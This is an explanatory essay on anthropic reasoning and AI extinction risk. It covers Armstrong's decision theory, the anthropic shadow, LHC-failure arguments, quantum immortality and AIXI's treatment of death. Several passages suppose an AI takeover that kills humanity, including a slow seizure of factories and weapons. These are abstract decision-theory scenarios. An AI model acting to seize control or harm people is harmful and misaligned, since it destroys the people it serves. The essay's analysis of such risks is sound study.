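People disagree about how to assign probabilities when part of their evidence is that they exist. The two leading rules, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, can give different answers. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to work out what people should do without choosing between these rules. He uses only the probabilities an outsider would give each possible world and what the decision-maker cares about.

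His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can spend £*y* on a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

A total utilitarian wants to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If Beauty is a total utilitarian and treats her two awakenings as separate people, she adds together two gains if the coin lands tails. Buying is then worth 0.5 × 2(1 − *y*) − 0.5*y*, or 1 − 1.5*y*, so she should pay up to about 67p. An average utilitarian wants to maximise average wellbeing. If Beauty is an average utilitarian who knows the same facts and holds the same view about the coin, buying is worth 0.5(1 − *y*) − 0.5*y*, or 0.5 − *y*, so she should pay at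 most 50p.

Armstrong justifies these prices partly by a principle of consistency over time, under which a person can commit to a later decision unless they will have forgotten the commitment or changed their preferences by then. Beauty can decide on Sunday what price she wants her later selves to accept. Armstrong notes that people who violate independence change their preferences once part of a gamble has been settled, as the society in the coin example does.

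His full theory extends this approach to people who are not identical. It lets them treat their choices as linked if believing in the link would make it true. They then maximise expected utility using each world's ordinary probability.

If Beauty is an average utilitarian, the most she should pay for the coupon also depends on how many other people exist, even though the coupon doesn't affect them. With one other person, she should pay up to 57p. With ten, the limit is 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number grows. This resembles the coin example, in which an outcome unrelated to AI changed which choice about AI was best under the survival-only rule. In both cases, the part that the decision doesn't affect matters because it changes how much the rest contributes to an average.

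### What these agents would do about an empty world

Selfish agents come closest to the question of annihilation, because some worlds in Armstrong's examples don't contain them. In one version, there are two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, with equal chances for each. If it lands tails, both do. Armstrong calls Beauty physically selfish if she cares only about the person with her own body. She gives a world that contains only Snow White a value of zero, but that world keeps its 25% probability. For her, buying the coupon is worth:

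0.25 × (−*y*) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5(1 − *y*) = 0.5 − 0.75*y*

She should pay up to 67p. She gets the same price whether she counts her own absence as zero or drops it, so the example doesn't favour either method. If she drops the world without her and divides by the 0.75 chance that she exists, buying is worth about 0.67 − *y*. Her chance of not existing is 25% whether or not she buys the coupon, so the equal-risk proof guarantees that the two rules agree.

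Armstrong also describes a psychologically selfish Beauty, who cares about whichever identical person exists if the coin lands heads. The definitions can extend to a world with nobody in it, assuming that the values in the build-or-wait example measure what each agent cares about.

| Agent | Value of a world with no one in it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Zero, because there is no wellbeing to add up | Wait |
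| Average utilitarian | Undefined, because the average is zero divided by zero | Wait if she treats it as zero; build if she leaves it out |
| Physically selfish | Zero, as in other worlds without her | Wait |
| Psychologically selfish | Not specified, because there is no identical person for her to care about | Wait if she treats it as zero; build if she leaves it out |

An average utilitarian who left out empty worlds would be following the survival-only rule only if she counted a world as empty once AI had killed everyone in it. If she averages over everyone who ever lives, the people in that world's past give it an average like any other, and she has no reason to leave it out.

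Armstrong does not settle the matter. The closest he comes is a discussion of the Doomsday argument, which claims that humanity is likely to die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. He imagines an event with probability *p* that would let humanity survive and bring the total number of humans to Ω. Without it, the total stops at a smaller number, ω. An average utilitarian can have a coupon that pays £1 if this event happens, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability happens. Her expected gains are:

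survival coupon: *p* ÷ Ω

unrelated coupon: *p* × [*p* ÷ Ω + (1 − *p*) ÷ ω]

If *p* is one half and Ω is ten times ω, the unrelated coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to her. She prefers it only because it can pay out when the population is small, when £1 raises the average more, so she isn't betting on doom. Armstrong concludes that the result is a quirk of her values and gives nobody extra reason to fear extinction.

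In this example, humanity's total population stops growing but never falls to zero, and the formula would fail if ω were zero. The agent is also choosing between coupons, and neither coupon changes the chance of extinction. In Armstrong's theory, every world keeps its ordinary probability, so people have no reason to rescale probabilities before they choose. The theory leaves open how much they should value a world with no one in it, which is the point immortalists dispute.

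### Ghosts that can do nothing

The LessWrong post *Anthropically Blind* argues that one way of treating death as special, the anthropic shadow, is inconsistent on reflection. The anthropic shadow is the claim that survivors underestimate past catastrophe risk because the catastrophes left no witnesses. Thomas (2024) also rejects this claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, but the post's argument is more directly about choice.

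The author compares two versions of a game. Losing kills the player in the first version, while in the second it turns the player into a ghost that can't sense or do anything. Each choice has the same physical effects in both versions, so the author says that "ghosts are as good as gone". A player who cares only about the utility of the results should make the same choices in both. The player in the second version never dies, and so has no use for special reasoning about death. The author concludes that the player in the first version shouldn't use it either.

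In the comments, a reader described a set of coins that kills the player if they all land the same way, and pointed out that the danger could still be high after many lucky rounds. The author agreed, but said the same would be true if the coins led the player to a diamond instead of killing them. If the reasoning is the same for diamonds, it doesn't depend on dead players being unable to observe the result.

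The survival-only rule fails the ghost test if ghosts count as observers. Building is then worth 45 when annihilation leaves powerless ghosts behind and 90 when it leaves nobody, although nothing else differs. But an immortalist can deny that something without experience is an observer, and score building at 90 in both versions.

One commenter objected that a player's choices should depend on whether being a ghost is more like heaven or hell. The author replied that the ghost stage, by definition, begins only when all sensory experience has ended. This answers the commenter but also makes the immortalist's reply easier, because such a ghost has nothing an immortalist cares about. Another commenter thought the argument also worked against quantum immortality, provided people care about branches in proportion to their weight, but immortalists reject that condition. The post gives people a good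 reason not to let the finality of death distort their beliefs, but doesn't show that they must care about branches in which nobody survives.

### Death as missing probability

A mathematical model of a learning agent shows how a calculation can take death into account without explicitly including it. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to get as much reward as possible over time. AIXI is an idealised agent of this kind that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. It needs more computation than any real machine could perform, so researchers use it to study how very capable agents might behave in principle.

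The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For example, if only two observations are possible and AIXI gives them probabilities of 60% and 30%, it estimates a 10% chance that it will observe nothing and never act again.

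Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though its calculation contains no term for death. This is like entering a zero for the missed exam in the earlier comparison. The agent multiplies each future reward by its probability but doesn't divide by the chance of surviving, so any chance of death lowers the total.

The probabilities in the model can also be rescaled to add up to one, which corresponds to the division in the survival-only rule. This produces what Martin and colleagues call a safe environment, in which the agent cannot die. They prove that each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that it is in the safe version of its environment, relative to the real one. Only its death could be evidence for the real version, and it cannot learn from that. Its estimated chance of dying on its current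 course approaches zero over time, whatever the real danger. But an agent that has taken only safe actions may still believe that a different action would kill it.

Death has a fixed reward of zero, so whether the agent prefers it depends on the other rewards. In most models of this kind, raising or lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Here it can, because the agent has no explicit reward for death, and death's value stays at zero. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment and receives only non-negative rewards will avoid certain immediate death if it can get any positive reward by doing something else. If all its rewards are negative, it will choose certain immediate death whenever it can.

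The same thing happens in the build-or-wait example. If someone subtracts 100 from the value of every outcome with survivors but leaves annihilation at zero, the flourishing world is worth 0, the fair world −50 and waiting −40.

| Option | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | −40 |
| Build | 45 | 0 − 5 + 0 = −5 |
| Certain annihilation | 0 | 0 |

The order is completely reversed, although nothing about anyone's life has changed. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this effect for safety by giving an AI negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end itself.

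The survival-only rule avoids this particular problem. Under that rule, building is worth −10 and waiting −40 after the change, so building is still ahead by 30. The standard rule also gives the same ranking as before if the value of annihilation falls by 100 along with everything else, because building is then worth −55 and waiting −40. But anyone who gives annihilation a value of zero has to set the rest of the scale so that a future worth zero is no better or worse than an empty world. Otherwise, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

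## What survival can tell us about the size of the risk

The two societies in the build-or-wait example disagree about what to do, but both put the chance of annihilation at 50%. Nobody could get that figure by counting past annihilations, because an annihilation leaves no one to count it. Some people conclude that a long record of survival is no evidence of how large the danger is, so it may be much greater than it looks. Others feel sure of surviving and conclude that the danger is smaller than it looks. Both conclusions are about how likely extinction is, and someone could accept either without changing their mind about how bad it would be.

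### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives people "a false sense of security" about the risk of catastrophes that could end it. However often catastrophes sterilised planets, observers would always find themselves on one that had escaped. Our survival does not even seem to rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky.

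Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that did not rely on Earth's survival. Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything destroyed their part of space. Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's late formation to calculate that natural catastrophes sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. They warned that this limit does not in general cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, so it is not a reason to think the risk from AI is low.

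*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave this underestimation of past risk its name. In the paper's example, each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of ending humanity. Survivors looking back will typically find an eruption in only one period out of eleven (5 ÷ 55), although the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

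### Survival is part of the evidence

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it applies to the wrong question. Survivors who already know that the true chance is one in two should expect to find a frequency of one in eleven. But real survivors know the frequency and want to work out the chance. They also know that they survived, which the calculation assumes instead of counting as evidence.

Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption. They consider two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period.

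| | Chance of eruption is 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Probability of finding one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Probability of surviving and finding one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Given survival, the single eruption favours the higher rate by about four to one, but survival itself favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate, which matches the observed frequency, by about 72 to one. Thomas compares the mistake to reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

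The shadow seems convincing partly because of a familiar comparison. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, and so learns nothing about how many small fish the pond contains. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has big holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that the pond contains no small fish. The existence of observers on Earth is like the holes in that net. It is more likely if fatal eruptions are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare.

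Thomas also tests whether it matters that people could not have observed their own extinction. In his example, Jack lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such danger, and knows Earth's whole history. She could have watched humanity die out, so she should conclude from its survival that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about both planets, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should affect their estimates of how often fatal eruptions happen, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

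If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom discarded useful evidence to correct a bias that wasn't there. Their method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between catastrophes, at 95% confidence. Treating the survival of Earth's region of space as direct evidence raises that minimum to about 4.5 billion years.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Thomas's argument relies on people trusting ordinary chances even when those chances affect how many people will exist. He expects this to be controversial, because the two leading rules for reasoning from one's own existence lead to different conclusions in such cases. A person who follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reasons as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the group they count themselves as part of. A person who follows the self-indication assumption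 (SIA) treats their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

The economist Philip Trammell compared the two rules in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper. His example has at most two periods, with one observer in each. The risk of extinction after the first period is either 50% or zero, with equal probability.

| World | Prior probability | Weight of each observer under SIA | Weight of each observer under SSA |
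|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, ends after one period | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| Risky, lasts two periods | 25% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Safe, lasts two periods | 50% | 50 | 25 |

SIA gives every observer the full probability of their world, while SSA divides it among the observers who live there. For someone in the first period, SIA gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 50 ÷ 100, or 1/2, and SSA gives it 37.5 ÷ 62.5, or 3/5. SSA's figure is higher because a random observer is certain to be the first in a world that has only one, which is the reasoning of the Doomsday argument on a small scale.

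Only two of the worlds contain a second period. For someone who reaches it, the probability that the risk was 50% is 25 ÷ 75 under SIA and 12.5 ÷ 37.5 under SSA, which both equal 1/3. Someone unsure whether the daily chance of rain was 50% or zero would reach the same answer after one dry day. Surviving is therefore evidence of safety under either rule, and the probability that the risk was 50% falls further under SSA because it started higher.

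If there are two such planets, the rules give different final probabilities. SIA again lowers the probability of the risky hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3, while SSA lowers it from about 59% to 37%. (Trammell gives the 59% figure as 5/8, but his sum comes to 17/29.) A person could keep the estimate at 1/2 after survival in the one-planet example only by first picking a period at random and then picking among the worlds that have an observer in it. Trammell doesn't think anyone endorses this rule.

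The same reasoning applies to AI, within limits. Suppose people give even odds to two hypotheses: that each new AI system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that none has any chance. After surviving five systems, they should give the first hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 33. But if AI resembles Yudkowsky's gold-producing bomb, which is harmless below a certain size, the smaller systems were never going to kill anyone, and surviving them provides almost no evidence about the danger of the large one.

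### Failures of a particle collider

In September 2008, a mechanical failure damaged the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, reported that many people had offered an anthropic explanation. On this view, the machine would have destroyed the world if it had worked, so only people who saw it fail were still there to discuss it. He thought this explanation premature after one failure, but asked whether 10, 20 or 50 would be enough. There was already little reason to worry, because Tegmark and Bostrom had put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion, assuming that nature produces similar collisions far more often than accelerators do.

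One reader calculated that, starting from odds of a billion to one against danger, thirteen failures would make it as likely as not that the collider is dangerous. The reader assumed that a safe collider fails one time in five, but that anyone who survives a dangerous one must have seen it fail. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five.

Another reader, simon2, found the mistake by listing all four possible outcomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the collider has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a 20% chance of failing whether or not it is dangerous.

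| | Fails | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2% | 8% (nobody survives) |
| Safe | 18% | 72% |

If the collider fails, the chance that it is dangerous is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, the same as before. The anthropic explanation has the same flaw as the argument about volcanoes. Given survival, failure is evidence of danger, but the explanation leaves out that survival is itself evidence of safety. Survival alone lowers the chance of danger to 2 ÷ 92, or about 2%, and learning of the failure brings it back to 10%. A hundred failures would also leave the chance at 10%, as long as they are equally likely with a safe collider and a dangerous one.

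A comparison in the comments on Yudkowsky's post makes the result easier to accept. Guards hold 10,000 prisoners, and each morning they take away nine tenths of those remaining, chosen at random. Some prisoners think the guards free the people they take, and others think the guards execute them. The one prisoner left after the fourth morning has learned nothing about which group is right, because the chance of being left was the same either way.

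Yudkowsky explained in the thread that he had been using SSA without SIA, which he believed was wrong but could not improve on. Under many worlds, everyone alive after a dangerous collider was switched on would have seen it fail, compared with a fifth of them, by weight, if it was safe. With the figures above, SSA raises the chance of danger to about 36% if the reference class contains only people alive afterwards. But it is hard to see why people who lived before then should be left out. If they would make up nine tenths of all observers with a safe collider, the failure raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 11%.

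The failures could be evidence of danger if something connected the two, such as an unknown law of physics that both stopped the machine and made it deadly. A participant in a later discussion, *Seq Rerun How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many*, suggested that a million heads in a row from a carefully checked coin would be a good reason to stop tossing it, in case tails triggered a gun. Such a run would show that people had misunderstood the coin, and caution might be wise. But the run alone would not be evidence of a gun, because a coin that always lands heads does so whether or not there is a gun.

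Someone else in the original thread asked whether the failure to build an AI more capable than people showed that building one would destroy humanity. It did not, for the same reason. In 2008 nobody could have built such an AI, whether or not it would have been safe.

### Whether survivors should believe in many worlds

Survival might also be evidence for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Suppose a person has lived through ten quantum events, each with an even chance of killing them. The chance of this was 1 in 1,024 if there is only one world, but if many worlds is true, some version of the person was certain to survive. If those are the right probabilities to compare, someone who began by giving many worlds a 10% chance should now give it about 99%. This case is idealised and gives nobody a reason to take such a risk.

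Papineau rejected the comparison in 2004. The survivor has learned that they themselves survived, not only that somebody did, and he holds that this is no more likely if there are many worlds than if there is one.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* points out that philosophers have a very similar dispute over whether many universes can explain why the physical constants suit life. Roger White objects that other universes do not explain why *this* one suits life, since they could not have affected its chances of doing so. O'Brien argues that White's objection and Papineau's either both succeed or both fail. This is awkward for Papineau, Carroll and Wallace, who have all shown some sympathy for explaining the constants by observation selection.

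O'Brien adds that "I am the survivor" gives someone new information only if there are hidden facts about identity of the kind Carroll rejects. On Carroll's view, a person who says this after the gamble can only be referring to the survivor, so they have learned only that the survivor survived. But in an ordinary measurement, they could have found themselves in another branch with a different result.

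These problems are real for the philosophers O'Brien has in mind, but a mortalist can object without relying on hidden facts about identity. If every result is certain to happen somewhere, we can test many worlds only by treating results with a low branch weight as unlikely. Someone who measures ten particles and gets the same unlikely series of results cannot claim that it supports many worlds just because somebody was bound to see it, so O'Brien's argument works only if survival is an exception to this rule.

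Suppose a friend watches the ten events from safety. For her they are ordinary measurements, so they give her no new reason to believe in many worlds. Even after the survivor tells her everything they know, the survivor is 99% confident in many worlds and she is 10% confident, although they differ only in which person each one is. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill suggests that this difference cannot justify such a large disagreement. O'Brien could accept the disagreement as a consequence of observation selection, but even then the survivor would have learned only about physics. O'Brien treats what to expect from another gamble as a separate question.

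### A digit of pi and seven coins

In a puzzle by the economist James Miller, someone feels sure of surviving a danger they have not yet faced. They guess the tenth digit of pi, with a 10% chance of being right, and go to sleep. They wake only if the guess is right or if seven quantum coins tossed overnight all land heads, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening.

A sleeper who wakes should think their guess was probably right. Out of 1,280 sleepers, about 128 guess correctly and wake. Of the other 1,152, about nine wake because of the coins. So 128 of the 137 survivors, or 93%, guessed correctly.

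The difficulty arises for a sleeper who believes in quantum immortality. She is already sure she will wake, so it seems she can use the 93% before she goes to sleep, which would make her astonishingly good at guessing digits of pi. Miller finds this nonsensical. He suggests she should expect the coins to save her, because they land differently in different branches while the digit is the same in all of them.

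In the AI version, a correct guess corresponds to being wrong about the danger, and the coins correspond to luck. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that AI is safe, and that if it is not, humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving. If they are also sure of surviving, they have to decide whether the reason will be that AI is safe or that humanity is lucky, and the answer could affect how they invest. Turchin and Miller (2025) argue that anyone who holds both beliefs must reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning (the usual method of revising probabilities in light of evidence).

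The online version of *Quantum Immortality* offers three responses. One is to give up estimating probabilities, which is unnecessary because the 10% and the 93% apply to people with different evidence. Before the sleeper goes to bed, there is an 89% chance that her guess is wrong and she will not wake. If she does wake, she can rule that out, and the probability that she guessed correctly rises to 93%. A reader of the online version made the same point and added that both figures could be checked by counting.

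Another response, accepting the 93% in advance, would overstate the chance of a correct guess. If all 1,280 sleepers looked up the digit before going to bed, about one in ten would find that they had guessed correctly, however sure they were of waking.

The mistake is to treat being sure of surviving as evidence that the guess is right. If being sure of surviving means that some successor will wake in some branch, many worlds makes this certain whether the guess is right or wrong, so the chance of a correct guess stays at 10%. To get 93%, the sleeper needs the evidence of someone who has woken, and she doesn't have it. She can reason as if she did only by leaving out the branches in which she dies, but whether she may leave them out is the question she is trying to answer.

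In the AI version, this would lower the probability that AI is dangerous from 90% to 7%, although nobody had learned anything about AI. The result also becomes more reassuring the deadlier a dangerous AI would be. If a dangerous AI left humanity a one-in-a-million chance of survival instead of 1 in 128, the same calculation would put the probability that AI is dangerous below 1 in 100,000.

One reader compared belief in quantum immortality to hearing from a genie that you will become immortal. If the genie could see the future, its answer would be evidence that AI is safe, because it would give that answer more often in worlds where AI was safe. Under the many-worlds interpretation, someone survives in some branch whether or not AI is safe, as long as luck could save someone, so quantum immortality doesn't provide the same evidence.

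### Signs of a survival still to come

Turchin takes the "future anthropic shadow" response most seriously. If people are going to survive AI, he suggests, events may already be making their survival easier. His examples include shortages of computer chips and a greater risk of war over Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. Either could slow AI down. He notes that the name is misleading because the original anthropic shadow concerned past risks.

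In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin bases a forecast on this idea. He argues that if AI is close, dangerous and hard to control, people should take seriously the prospect of a disaster before the early 2030s that sets AI back by years or decades without causing extinction. His examples are a war between the United States and China and a biological attack linked to AI. He admits that philosophers dispute the premise and assumes it for the sake of the essay.

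Suppose that a chip shortage happens in 20% of branches, and that humanity survives AI in half of those but in only 10% of the rest. Then 56% of the branches with survivors had a shortage, so future historians may well remember one. But people alive before the danger arrives exist in every branch, including those where AI will later wipe out humanity, and only 20% of them see a shortage. They therefore have no reason to expect one more often than usual. They can raise their estimate of survival from 18% to 50% if they see a shortage, because a shortage slows AI, and should lower it to 10% if chips are plentiful.

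Karlin answers that futures full of observers should count for more. In Trammell's example, a person who used SIA and did not know which period they were in would favour the safe world, giving the risky hypothesis a probability of 3/7 instead of the prior 1/2. But on learning that they were in the first period, they would return to 1/2. A person who used SSA and knew they were in the first period would give it 3/5, which is more pessimistic than the prior. Neither rule gives people living before the danger any extra reason to expect to escape it.

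Turchin recognises that learning one's place in time usually cancels the optimism, and considers a way to avoid this. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, he would have Beauty raise the chance of tails to two thirds because tails brings two awakenings, and keep it there after she learns that it is Monday. But she wakes on Monday however the coin lands, so the experimenters could toss it on Monday night. She would then give a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet a two-thirds chance of landing tails. One reader called this "an obvious way to lose all your money via betting". Turchin says he has not proved that a future shadow exists, and that it is unclear how future survival could affect the present.

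Karlin also gives ordinary reasons to fear a war over Taiwan, including China's growing navy and the rivalry over AI. People can judge his forecast on those reasons, which would be just as strong if nobody were going to survive.

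## Whether an AI catastrophe would fit the argument

Even if the immortalists are right that a person facing a survival gamble may ignore the branches in which they die, an AI catastrophe might meet none of the conditions for applying their argument. A quantum event must decide whether the person lives, and, under Tegmark's conditions, death must come before the person can notice it. For a society to ignore the bad branches altogether, those branches must also contain no observers.

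### A danger that nearly all branches share

Engineers may not know whether a powerful AI will turn against people, much as a card player doesn't know the top card of a shuffled deck. The design either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, and if it does, nearly every branch that develops from the present has it too.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion illustrated this point with a computer program that runs for ten minutes and should give 63. The world branches an enormous number of times during the run, but the program gives 63 in practically every branch, since otherwise nobody could rely on computers. If a programming mistake makes the answer 62, the program gives 62 in practically every branch too. The participant thought humanity's fate might likewise be already settled but too complicated for anyone to work out.

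In the build-or-wait example, building has a 50% chance of annihilation. Suppose that figure reflects only ignorance about the design, which is equally likely to kill everyone in every branch or no one in any branch. If the design is safe, the survivors' average is still 90. If it is deadly, the people who built it have no successors in any branch, so an immortalist cannot claim that their experience continues. That outcome has a value of zero, as it would in a single world. Building is then worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45, the same as under the standard rule, so an immortalist should wait. The survival-only rule as written would still drop the deadly case and give 90, but the immortalist argument no longer gives a reason to drop it.

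Some of the 50% could come from quantum events. Let *u* be the probability that the design is deadly in every branch, and suppose quantum events account for the rest. For an immortalist, building is worth 90 × (1 − *u*), which is more than 60 only if *u* is below one third. So at least 17 of the 50 percentage points would have to come from quantum events rather than ignorance.

An immortalist who relies on a very large universe, as Turchin does, has a partial answer. If an accident in training determines whether a design is safe or deadly, people on distant planets with exactly the same memories as ours may have ended up with a safe one. But if the training method reliably produces deadly systems, it does so on those planets too. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth for AI.

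### Whether any branch escapes

The participant who gave the computer example also claimed that AI might well kill everyone in every branch. Another participant, who said they understood quantum physics quite well, thought this was almost certainly false because it allows no exceptions.

The second participant returned to the computer example, supposing that a cosmic ray corrupts a given unit of memory with a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>, and that the calculation fails only if 20 units go wrong, each protected by error correction that takes ten separate hits to defeat. The chance of failure is then 10<sup>−2400</sup>. If all the world's computers ran such calculations at their present combined speed, the expected rate would be about one failure every 10<sup>2370</sup> years. Even so, the calculation fails in some branches. The Earth is far less predictable than a computer, since small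 disturbances in the weather and in living things grow into large ones. The second participant was therefore sure that humanity survives AI in some branches, but left open whether those branches are as common as ones where the weather changes or as rare as ones where cosmic rays make the calculation fail.

By the end, the two participants disagreed about less than it first seemed. The second accepted that ignorance about AI matters more than quantum chance, and that the branches certain to exist need not account for most of the chance that AI goes well. The first admitted choosing a poor example, and put humanity's chance of surviving AI at 1% or more, but only because humans are limited in what they can predict, which would be equally true if there were only one world.

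If some branch always escapes, an immortalist has a successor even when the design is deadly. Let *f* be the average value of life in those freak branches. Because an immortalist ignores how little weight they have, building is worth:

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × *f* = 45 + 0.5*f*

This is more than 60 only if *f* is above 30. Pooling the survivors from both cases would bring the score back to about 90, because the freak branches have hardly any weight. But pooling treats survival as evidence that the design is safe before anyone has survived, which is the mistake in Miller's puzzle. An immortalist therefore has to ask how people would live if they escaped by a fluke from an AI that kills everyone in almost every other branch.

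### Splitting the timeline on purpose

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed creating branches that would escape extinction. Its author pointed out that choosing the colour of a house by quantum measurement splits the world but doesn't help, because an AI would threaten both branches equally. A measurement that settled something important, such as whether a large charitable funder backs OpenAI, might make the dangers in the two branches less alike. If each branch had a 50% chance of extinction and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 75% instead of 50%. The author acknowledged that the total weight of survival would stay the same.

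A commenter gave a clearer example. Suppose either investing in AI or not investing makes a catastrophe 98% likely, the other choice prevents it, and people have no idea which is which. If they decide by tossing an ordinary coin, there is a 49% chance of catastrophe. If they use a quantum coin, they invest in one branch and not in the other, so one branch is certain to be safe, though the average chance of catastrophe is still 49%. The commenter noted that this also makes it nearly certain that a large share of branches will suffer a catastrophe, which should trouble anyone who thinks it matters whether a thing happens at all.

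Replacing an ordinary coin with a quantum one could reverse an immortalist's decision about whether to build. Suppose society has two AI designs and knows that exactly one is deadly in every branch, but cannot tell which. If it picks one by any ordinary method, building is worth 45 to an immortalist. If it picks by quantum measurement, half the branches by weight are certain to contain survivors, so the value rises to 90, which beats waiting. Under the standard rule, building is worth 45 either way, and a quantum coin doesn't make anyone's survival more likely.

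The author later became less excited about the idea and added a note saying that the number of branches is already so vast that some very probably survive anyway, and that one more split could at most double it. The author had first replied that escapes without deliberate splitting would have to be very strange. For example, the first few researchers to work out how to build such an AI might all die of aneurysms until governments noticed and banned the research. But another commenter relayed a friend's observation that molecular noise affects how genes recombine when eggs and sperm form. Different people are therefore born in different branches, which would make societies diverge within a few hundred years at most.

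The point about genes shows that branches diverge on their own, but mostly over generations. That is little reassurance if a deadly AI is five years away, because the same people will be building it in nearly every branch.

### How little weight the survivors might have

In another forum debate, some participants hoped that humans in branches where AI turns out well would use some of their resources to save people in branches where it doesn't, perhaps by recreating them in simulations or by making it worthwhile for an AI to spare them. A sceptic answered that the survivors might have too little weight to provide enough resources. The sceptic set a threshold of 2<sup>−75</sup>, or about one in 38 billion trillion, as roughly the weight at which survivors could devote one star's worth of resources to the rescue. The sceptic guessed that, once people are dying, the branches in which those same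 people survive have far less weight than that.

Two critics thought that the weight, measured from today, must be much higher. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. Ten quantum events with even odds, starting a decade ago, might have been enough to spare the researcher an illness, for instance by changing the weather, and so add a week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it lowers the risk by about one in ten trillion. The branches with the extra week have a weight of one in 1,024, which reduces the effect on humanity's overall chances to about one in ten quadrillion. That is still more than three million times 2<sup>−75</sup>. One critic added that if the weight were as low as 2<sup>−100</sup>, the sceptic would do better to work on malaria than on AI safety.

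The sceptic accepted the argument for some futures that seemed possible, and said the answer depends on when the count starts. Seventy-five quantum events fifty years ago could have replaced much of the present population with different people, and would very probably have been enough. Once people can hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching, 75 would very probably be too few. For a doomed world counted from today, the sceptic's best guess was that 75 would also be too few, but they were open to persuasion.

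Another participant noticed that part of the disagreement came from confusing the weight of the surviving branches with a person's uncertainty about that weight. Someone who thinks the weight is equally likely to be one half or 2<sup>−100</sup> has an average estimate of about a quarter. That is a good reason to work on AI safety, since there is an even chance that the work could matter, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the branches survive in either case.

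Branches that separated fifty years ago also don't help an immortalist who is deciding today, because the people in them are not that person's successors. Some people have a much narrower view of who counts as a successor. The sceptic had watched a friend lose a treat on a quantum coin toss and mourn that a different person would get to eat it.

### A slow or incomplete catastrophe

A deadly AI might need months to gain control of factories, weapons or supplies before it struck, and people would probably notice at least some of what was happening.

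Suppose the takeover in the example lasts a year, and living through that year and then dying is worth −10. Every branch now has successors, so an immortalist who averages over all of them cannot drop any branch. Building is worth 45 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40, which is less than the 60 from waiting. An immortalist could still drop the takeover branch by averaging separately at each moment, but would then have to treat every slow illness the same way.

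A takeover could also leave some people alive, perhaps because they live somewhere remote or the AI has no reason to look for them. Suppose that building kills everyone in 40% of outcomes and nearly everyone in another 10%, and that the survivors' lives in that 10% are so hard that their world is worth zero. The survival-only value of building is then 45 ÷ 0.6 = 75, compared with 90 if the AI had killed them as well. Building is still the better choice under the rule, but killing more people raises the value of building, as with the device that destroyed the fair world.

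### AI systems as observers

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could have experiences. If the systems that replaced humanity had them, the world after a takeover would contain observers, so the survival-only rule would include it. If that world had value *a*, building would score 45 + 0.5*a*, which is more than 60 only if *a* is above 30. If the systems had no experiences, their world would be excluded and building would score 90. A society following the rule would therefore need to know whether AI systems that do not yet exist will be conscious.

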